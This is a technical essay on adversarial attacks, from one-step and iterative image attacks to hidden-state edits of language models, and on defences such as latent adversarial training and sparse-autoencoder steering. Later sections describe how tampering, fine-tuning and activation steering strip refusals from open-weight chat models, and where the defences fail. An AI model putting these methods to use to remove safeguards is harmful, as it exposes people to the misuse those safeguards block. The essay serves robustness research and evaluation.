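A test of whether extra steps make edits more reliable would have to compare a fixed vector, a single gradient step and a loop of steps on the same inputs. The single step and the loop would also have to use the same score and move the hidden state the same total distance.

The main result would be the share of inputs for which the edit makes the answer worse, according to a measure that the edit didn't use. If the model samples its answers at random, a second unedited answer will often be worse than the first, so the test needs several answers per input or a comparison between two unedited runs. The sample also has to be large. With 500 inputs and a third made worse, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

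The researchers would then repeat the whole procedure with new training examples and random starts, and report every run, not just the best. They would also check whether the same inputs failed each time. If so, a user could learn to recognise those inputs and leave them unedited. Failures would be harder to avoid if they affected different inputs in each run.

Finally, the test should include inputs unlike the training data, such as prompts with conflicting instructions, and record both the edit's own score and the behaviour. If a loop reached its target score on 95% of new inputs but improved the behaviour on only 60%, it would have reached the target without improving the behaviour on at least 35% of them.

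## What do one-step and many-step attacks show about measuring robustness?

Years before the steering work of 2023, researchers compared one large step with many small ones to find adversarial examples for image classifiers. These are images changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong answer. The vector they changed was the image itself, as a list of pixel values. The score was the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls.

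A classifier is robust on an image if it stays correct under every allowed change to that image. Researchers can't try every change, so they search for one that makes the classifier wrong, and how robust it appears depends on how well they search.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that takes a single step:

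x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the image, L is the loss, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into 1 and each negative entry into −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes sense because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient stays constant at (0.3, −0.1), and each pixel may change by up to 0.5. The sign method changes the pixels by (0.5, −0.5), which raises the loss by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Following the gradient until the first pixel reaches its limit changes them by about (0.5, −0.17), which raises the loss by only about 0.17.

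If the loss is linear throughout the allowed region, no attack can do better than the one-step sign method. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels, where g is the gradient. Each pixel can change by at most ε, so no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|, and the sign method reaches that maximum for every pixel. Extra steps would not help, just as they do not help with a linear probe.

The total increase in loss, ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|, grows with the number of pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. With ε = 8/255 and an average |gᵢ| of 0.05, the loss would rise by about 4.8, making the correct label about 120 times less probable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up in this way.

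They first tested the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the sign method is exact. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper found that an image and its altered version usually lie on different pieces. A path from the image in the attack's direction also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. So the network is not exactly linear along the attack's direction, but the gradient may change very little at each boundary, so one step can still work well.

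### Projected gradient descent as an attack

The many-step attack recalculates the gradient as it goes:

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + η sign(∇L(x + δₖ)))

Here δₖ is the total change after k steps and η is the step size. If a pixel's change exceeds the limit ε, the projection Π cuts it back to ε.

Suppose each of two pixels may change by up to 1, and changing them by (a, b) changes the loss by a + 3ab − 0.5b. The gradient at the start is (1, −0.5), so the one-step attack raises the first pixel by 1 and lowers the second by 1. This lowers the loss by 1.5, because lowering the second pixel raises the loss only while the first is near its original value.

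With η = 0.25, PGD first steps in the same wrong direction, to (0.25, −0.25). The gradient there is (0.25, 0.25), so the next steps raise both pixels. After six steps PGD reaches (1, 1), where the loss has risen by 3.5, the largest increase the limit allows. With η = 0.5, PGD moves to (0.5, −0.5), returns to (0, 0), and alternates between these two points forever. Starting from a random point such as (0.2, 0.3) avoids this cycle.

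Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point of PGD matters in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

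The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between images. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with ε = 4/255 and steps a quarter that size. The attack took three steps on the median image but can take thousands on some others. They also found that projected gradient descent (PGD) often gets stuck in a cycle, usually between two points on the edge of the allowed region. With a fixed step size and no randomness, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself, so they stop it there. This gives the same result with up to 96% less computation.

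### Catastrophic overfitting

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and teaches the classifier to label the altered version correctly. With a ten-step attack, this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers wanted to use one step instead.

One-step training can fail suddenly, with the classifier learning to withstand the one-step attack but losing nearly all its accuracy under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

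Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained it with the one-step attack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The collapse came around epoch 23, an epoch being one pass through the training data:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
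|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who tested only with the one-step attack would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed region. At 0.95, the loss is nearly linear in that region and a single step works well. At 0.05, the gradient at the image is almost no help in predicting the gradient nearby.

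Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss only where the attack lands. Suppose changing one pixel by a changes the loss by a − a², where a can be at most 1. The attack jumps to a = 1, where the loss is the same as at the start. It skips the halfway point, where the loss is higher by 0.25. If that increase is enough to cause a mistake, the classifier fails on a small change but not on a larger one in the same direction.

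Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that small one-step changes fooled a real collapsed classifier more effectively than full-sized ones. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that the accuracy of a collapsed classifier trained against changes of 8/255 dropped sharply for one-step changes of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

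Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a single-layer network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, and switching it off raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find such filters in deep networks.

### Fixes, and why they work

Wong and colleagues' main fix was to start the single step from a random point in the allowed region. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts:

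| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopping before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
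| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

They credited the variety of changes that random starts produce. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed. They pointed out that a random start followed by projection also makes the average change smaller, which keeps it where the loss is closer to linear. When they replaced the random start with a plain step of 7/255, they got almost the same accuracy under PGD, 45.35% compared with 45.60%. PGD training also did equally well when they pushed every pixel's change to its limit, so variety made no difference there either. Random starts only postpone the problem, since training with them still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

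Their own fix, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point. This keeps the loss nearly linear, so one step remains a good attack. GradAlign prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as plain one-step training.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but dropped the projection after the step. This raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56% and allowed training at limits up to 11/255.

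SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the loss curves more sharply. It estimates the curvature from gradients that training already computes. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a classifier trained with SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Accuracy was only 0.42% with plain one-step training and 1.90% with an earlier fix that adds more random noise, so fixes that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other images.

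Teymourian and colleagues' results suggest that step size matters more than the variety they emphasise. Removing the random variation from SORA only lowered accuracy under a ten-step attack from 45.56% to 45.35%. Removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%.

Training with more than one step doesn't always prevent this collapse either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in classifiers trained against a two-step attack, though only at larger values of ε.

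### A weak search gives an upper bound

A classifier is not robust on an image if an attack finds a harmful change to it, but an attack that fails may have missed one. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a one-step attack fools the classifier on 300 of 1,000 images and PGD fools it on 550, robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a better attack could lower that bound further.

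Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined a classifier's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured with that attack. They retested published defences with a gradient-free method that changes the image slightly in random directions and uses the resulting changes in loss to choose each step. One defence, which cleaned images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy to 0%, and another fell from 75% to below 10%. The PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%.

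More gradient steps might not have exposed these defences. A defence can mask its gradients, making them too small or too noisy to guide a search, even though harmful changes still exist. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting as a form of gradient masking in which training makes the classifier's gradients useless to the one-step attack. A strong test therefore needs different kinds of search as well as many steps.

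Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The paper also warns against running existing attacks with their default settings, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. It recommends that testers study how a defence works and design an attack to defeat it.

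One way to check an attack is to try it on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a version of the defence that is as close as possible to the original but has a planted adversarial example. If the attack can't find that example, its failure on the original defence is poor evidence of robustness.

Even when an attack is strong, researchers usually report its average result, which can hide especially weak cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones close to the boundary between two classes. After PGD training, they took the images whose wrong labels the classifier had learned and used PGD to alter them until the classifier gave the true labels. This worked for 91.10% of them, while an attack with the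 same limit fooled the classifier on 36.82% of the images it had classified correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because restoring a correct label is probably easier than producing a wrong one, but they show how much the result can depend on which images the researchers test.

The same reasoning applies to hidden states. If a fixed vector fails to change a model's answer, another edit of the same size may still change it.

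### How much output can hidden states determine?

A language model has many more possible outputs than an image classifier, so researchers can measure how much of the output an edit determines. Fort (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, using eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Each test used a prompt of random tokens and a random target sequence that the model would almost never produce on its own. Fort added a vector to the hidden state of each of the first *a* tokens, just after the embedding layer. An optimiser adjusted these vectors for up to 300 steps, using gradients passed back through the whole model. A test succeeded if the model's top prediction matched the target token at every position.

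Longer targets were harder to produce. Fort recorded t_max, the target length at which half the tests succeeded, and found that it was proportional to the number of edited tokens:

t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one edited token can determine. For a model with κ = 24, editing the hidden states of two tokens can, half the time, dictate about 48 tokens of output. Editing only half of each vector's entries halves this length, and so does requiring the same edit to produce two different target outputs after two different prompts.

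Fort also calculated how many bits of input it takes to control one bit of output, and called this the attack resistance χ. Pythia-70M has 512 entries per hidden state, stored as 16-bit numbers, so one edited token provides 8,192 bits. Its κ is 24.2, and choosing one token from its vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits, so the edited token controls about 378 bits of output. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives χ ≈ 21.7.

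| Model | Parameters | Entries per hidden state | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

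Fort argues that models are easy to attack when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. If χ were the same for every model, κ would be proportional to the number of entries in the hidden state. The data fit this only roughly. The largest Pythia model's hidden states have 25% more entries than the next largest model's, but its κ is 18% lower. Among the three models whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, κ ranges from 43 to 128, so something besides dimension must matter, perhaps the training data.

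Replacing tokens gave much less control than editing hidden states. In Pythia-70M, dictating one output token required replacing about 12 tokens, and dictating four required replacing about 33. But a token carries far fewer bits than a hidden state, and the two attacks are much closer when compared by bits. Token replacement needed about 8 to 12 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 22 for hidden-state edits.

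The edits could also affect targets that were not adjacent to them. In the same model, putting up to 100 unedited tokens between the edit and the target made no visible difference. With about 2,000 in between, one edited token still determined about eight output tokens.

These figures depend on the search, just as robust accuracy does. A better optimiser might find edits that produce longer targets, so κ is a lower bound on sensitivity. Fort didn't test how well a single step would work. Fort also took the detailed measurements on hidden states before the first transformer layer, while most steering takes place near the middle of the model.

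Fort set no limit on the size of the edits, so the results don't show how small an edit would be enough. The minimum size probably depends on the edit's direction and the model, as the effects of equal-length edits did in tests by Dimakopoulos and colleagues.

### Why a pixel limit has no hidden-state equivalent

For images, people can check what the limit ε means. Many image files store each pixel value in 8 bits, so a change smaller than 1/255 of the full range disappears when the file is saved. Larger limits rely on human judgement. Goodfellow and colleagues justified ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits by noting that people can still read the altered digits, and Mądry and colleagues chose which changes to allow to try to capture whether two images look alike.

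Nobody looks at a hidden state, so we can't judge an edit to one by whether a person would notice it. Researchers have measured the size of an edit in several ways, including its relative length and the change in token probabilities, and haven't agreed on which to use. Carlini and colleagues note that even for ordinary inputs, the right limit depends on the task. For example, an attacker who disguises malicious software doesn't need to keep the changes small, as long as the program still works.

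A fixed limit on the size of a change can also become less strict in effect, because a network can increase the scale of its hidden states. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against changes to their hidden layers, an early form of latent adversarial training. In some networks, this training made the hidden values very large. A change of length 1 is 10% of a hidden state of length 10 but only 1% of one of length 100. Such a network would appear more robust at the same limit, although it might be just as sensitive to changes of the same relative size.

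Images and hidden states also differ in what counts as a mistake. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a model that changes its label is wrong. An edited hidden state may carry different information, and the model may be right to respond to it. Othello-GPT, for example, would have scored as more robust if edits to its internal board had not changed its predicted moves, but those moves would then have been wrong for the edited board.

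## What do iterative edits change for misuse and defence?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and someone who can edit a model's hidden states may be able to weaken that training. Defenders can use the same kind of edit to test their safeguards and train stronger ones.

### Who can edit hidden states

To edit a hidden state, a person has to control the software that runs the model. The developer has that control, and so do outside testers with special access and anyone who steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can make these edits. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't, because the provider's servers only accept and return text. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, but the provider still controls that process.

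A provider can filter a hosted model's inputs and outputs, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. The developer also can't recall the copies if a problem appears later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom to modify open-weight models the defining challenge for making them safe.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a general capability index on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368, and developers may have had stronger unreleased models.

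How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the cybersecurity measure, performs about as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

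### What iteration adds

Misuse doesn't require iterative edits, since researchers showed years ago that simple one-shot edits can weaken a chat model's refusals. People with the weights can also retrain the model, which usually weakens its safeguards more than editing its hidden states does.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of fine-tuning, some on harmless data, and one kind of hidden-state edit on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. An automatic judge rated how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less. Every model's compliance rating rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The hidden-state edit had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

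Iteration matters more to defenders, because it gives them a stronger test. A fixed vector tests only one direction, while an iterative search looks for the most damaging change within a size limit. Defenders can also train the model against whatever the search finds.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, is adversarial training with the changes made to hidden states instead of inputs. Researchers first used it on image classifiers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, extended it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their training objective is

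min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Here f is the part of the model below the edited layer and g is the part above it. The input is x, the correct output is y, and L is the loss. The change δ may have a length of at most ε, and θ stands for the model's weights. Training alternates between two searches:

1. The inner search holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to look for the change δ that raises the loss most.
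2. The outer search holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite the change.

The next batch needs a new inner search because the inputs and weights are different. The iteration happens only during training, so the finished model runs at normal speed with no edits.

Suppose a classifier should give the hidden state (2, 1) a positive score, and the score is a weighted sum of the two entries. Weights of (1, 2) give a score of 4 and weights of (2, 1) give 5, so both are correct. If the hidden state can be changed by any vector of length 2, the worst change points directly against the weights and lowers either score by 2 × √5, or about 4.47. The first classifier's score falls to −0.47, which is wrong, while the second's falls to 0.53, which is still correct. LAT favours the second classifier, whereas ordinary training does little to favour it over the first.

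The best layer to change depends on the model. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on fairly early ones for language models, such as the third of 24 in a text classifier. They also kept each entry of the edited state within the range seen in the current batch of examples, to reduce the risk of training on irrelevant states. Measuring the size of a change relative to each entry's normal variation made no clear difference.

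In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version of latent adversarial training. Its inner search looks for a change that brings out a specific unwanted behaviour, whereas the original accepts any change that raises the loss. They found changing several layers usually worked better than changing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. They changed only the prompt's hidden states, because the inner and outer searches train on different responses.

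### Gains and costs in the 2024 papers

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers hadn't foreseen. They planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, then trained each model further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to hidden states. None of these methods used any knowledge of the triggers.

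For an image classifier, latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best combinations of normal accuracy and robustness. Each method was scored by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between the two. LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 new kinds of attack and for triggers that were small patches. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of an image, and about 1% for a text classifier. In some configurations, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model respond more strongly to its trojan.

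Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against six kinds of prompt-based attack on Llama 3 8B. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average against the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training, and 1.8% after training that included LAT. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with LAT, while refusal training alone left it almost unchanged. The model trained with LAT still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

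These results don't isolate the effect of LAT, because the full method also trained against changes to the token embeddings. In the same paper's tests on Llama 2 7B, embedding training without LAT brought the success rate of every attack below 5%. The researchers also warn that the automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. An alternative called R2D2, which searches for harmful prompts during training, took over 700 times as much as the full method. Searching hidden states takes much less computation than searching text because hidden states are continuous, unlike text.

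Researchers are still trying to make LAT more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines LAT with a method that learns small edits to hidden states instead of retraining all the weights. These edits worked best when they covered a stretch of tokens at the end and avoided the last layers.

### LAT and sparse autoencoders against harmful prompts

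In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with several defences that edit hidden states while the model runs. Their own method, CC-Delta, edits hidden states through the features of a sparse autoencoder.

CC-Delta compares the same harmful request with and without the surrounding text of an attack. It keeps the features that change consistently and calculates the average change in each. When the model runs, the method shifts those features back towards their values without the attack.

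This looks like a complicated edit, but it amounts to adding a fixed vector. The autoencoder converts features z back into a hidden state by computing Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If the method adds a fixed shift d to the features, the converted state changes by

W(z + d) + b − (Wz + b) = Wd

The features z cancel, so Wd is the same for every hidden state. Assogba and colleagues can therefore calculate it once and add it directly to each hidden state, which is 13 to 29 times as fast as running the autoencoder for each token. CC-Delta is a one-shot edit and, like LAT, iterates only during training.

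The comparison covered 12 prompt-based attacks. The safety score is 100 when no attack produces a harmful answer. Utility is the average of general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. CC-Delta's strength in this table is the safest setting that lowered none of the three by more than 10 points:

| Model | No defence: safety / utility | Reminder prompt | CC-Delta | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
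| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

LAT was the safest defence in the table for all four models, but it degraded some models far more than others. On Qwen, it beat CC-Delta on both measures and lowered utility by only 1.6 points. On Llama, fluency fell from 99.8 to 31.6 and instruction following from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta can be about as safe as LAT on Llama with much better utility, and users can adjust its strength without retraining.

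One possible reason LAT's drawbacks are uneven is that the paper gives a single size limit for the inner search, while the lengths of hidden states can vary greatly between models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned this limit in each of their experiments. LAT also used about twice as much training data as CC-Delta, so the comparison is uneven in both directions.

The reminder prompt, which tells the model to behave responsibly, beat CC-Delta on Llama at this setting. CC-Delta also gave limited protection against an attack that adapts to the model's answers. With the same 10-point limit, it raised safety scores from 17–22 to 25–36. The detailed results for this attack cover CC-Delta, contrastive activation addition and OpenAI's moderation filter, but not LAT.

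### LAT against tampering

LAT has worked much less well against attackers who can edit the model. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). They applied a one-shot edit aimed at each model's refusals and measured how many harmful requests the edited model still refused. The original model refused 20.4%, the LAT model 16.9%, and a model trained against changes to its embeddings 38.1%. With 520 requests, the difference between the original and LAT models could be chance, but LAT clearly didn't help.

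Abbas and colleagues' proposed explanation is that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated refusal in fewer directions. In the LAT model, two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The LAT model resisted an edit computed from the original model better than one computed from its own hidden states, so a tester who reused the original model's edit would have overestimated the defence.

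LAT has done no better at making models permanently forget dangerous knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology with a method called RMU, with and without LAT. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 70% to 26% with RMU alone and to 32% with LAT added. The most effective tampering raised accuracy to 57% and 64% respectively, gains of 31 and 32 percentage points.

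*TamperBench* tested 21 models, including a LAT model and four other defended versions of Llama 3 8B. All five failed against at least one kind of tampering. One of the other four defences lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on the general knowledge test was 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In preliminary tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

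In their 2024 work on LAT, Casper and colleagues change a model's hidden states to find and fix weaknesses that someone might later exploit through ordinary inputs. They state that they are not considering attackers who have access to those states.

### Do hidden-state tests stand in for missed failures?

Hidden-state tests can help because there are far too many possible prompts to search. A set of prompts that all fail to produce harmful behaviour proves little about the others. Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings for several times their expected load. If a model keeps its safeguards under changes more extreme than any prompt could cause, it should also keep them under ordinary prompts.

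Researchers tested five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. Models that were more vulnerable to hidden-state edits also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success. The researchers then used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt-based attack. The correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt-based and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

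Che and colleagues also required each attack to work across many questions, because an edit optimised for one question can simply force a particular answer, as Fort's experiments showed. The success of such an edit is therefore little evidence of what the model knows.

The evidence is limited, partly because the 65 models are far from independent. They all come from the same original, and 64 of them were taken from eight stages of training with each of eight methods. The correlations were also weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still gave useful predictions. Nine other versions of Llama 3 8B were tested, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Among these, tampering did not clearly correlate with the five prompt-based attacks, but it did correlate well with a private attack carried out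 over several turns of conversation.

### Or do they test states that no prompt can cause?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that success with steering doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. It proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered hidden state.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. At a given layer, each prompt produces one hidden state per token. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them is very unlikely to produce exactly another.

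Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely differs from the state that another prompt produces. The squared distance between the two states is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero, and they construct weights for which the distance isn't zero. The result also covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

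The experiments used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states worked on ordinary states but failed at the first token on steered ones. Choosing the closest available token at each position mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering. Prompts containing many examples eventually produced behaviour similar to that of the steered model, but the hidden states moved farther from the steered ones.

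The proof concerns exact matches, so it weakens hidden-state tests less than it seems to. A random number between 0 and 1 almost surely can't be written exactly with six decimal places, but some six-place decimal is always within 0.0000005 of it. The proof also applies to edits too small to change a single word. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their experiment with examples also shows that a prompt can produce the same behaviour without reproducing the hidden state.

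Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that real inputs can't produce every hidden state. They saw this as an advantage, because a search that isn't limited to reachable states might trigger a failure even when the input that causes it is too hard to find. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training on unreachable states can improve a model's responses to real prompts. The damage to Llama in the 2026 comparison shows that a model may also lose useful abilities while learning to resist changes it will never encounter.

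For evaluation, the objection is stronger. Mishra and colleagues tested a LAT version of Llama 3 8B with a simple attack that works through text and with steering, and counted how often the model failed to refuse:

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

LAT completely stopped this attack for users who can only send text, although it seemed to achieve very little when judged by steering alone. This doesn't show that the model is safe, since Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that still got past their own LAT model.

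The two sets of results are compatible. Che and colleagues show that hidden-state tests can help rank models by their vulnerability to prompts, while Mishra and colleagues show that such tests can greatly overstate how vulnerable a particular model is. A more thorough search could improve the ranking but also increase the overstatement, because more steps make it easier to reach a state that no prompt would produce. Limiting the size of the change helps only if the limit reflects what prompts can do, and nobody has yet shown how to set such a limit.

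### Releasing weights and reporting evaluations

The dispute about realism hardly matters when a developer plans to release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can create any hidden state they like. The developer should assume that some users will remove the model's refusals, and test what it can do without them. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

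A defence for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights, because someone running a downloaded copy can leave out CC-Delta's added vector or a reminder prompt as easily as a text filter. LAT changes the weights, but the tampering results suggest it would only slow an attacker down.

Removing dangerous material before training has protected models for longer than adding defences afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with defences added after training, including one that used LAT. Filtering didn't harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study stopped an attacker who both supplied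 such information and fine-tuned the model.

For a hosted model, a successful hidden-state edit is a reason to look harder for a prompt with the same effect. The edit shows what could happen if someone stole the weights, but it doesn't measure the risk from ordinary users. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting results from edits and prompts separately instead of combining them into one figure for how easily a model misbehaves.

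Reports of hidden-state results should also give the layers edited, the size limit on the edit, the number of steps and whether one edit had to work for many prompts, so that readers can judge how hard the test was. They should include a measure of the edited model's general ability, because oversteering can make a model comply with requests it can no longer carry out. *TamperBench* found the same problem with fine-tuning. When the researchers maximised compliance with no limit on side effects, one model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so its high harmfulness score probably overstated how much help it could give.
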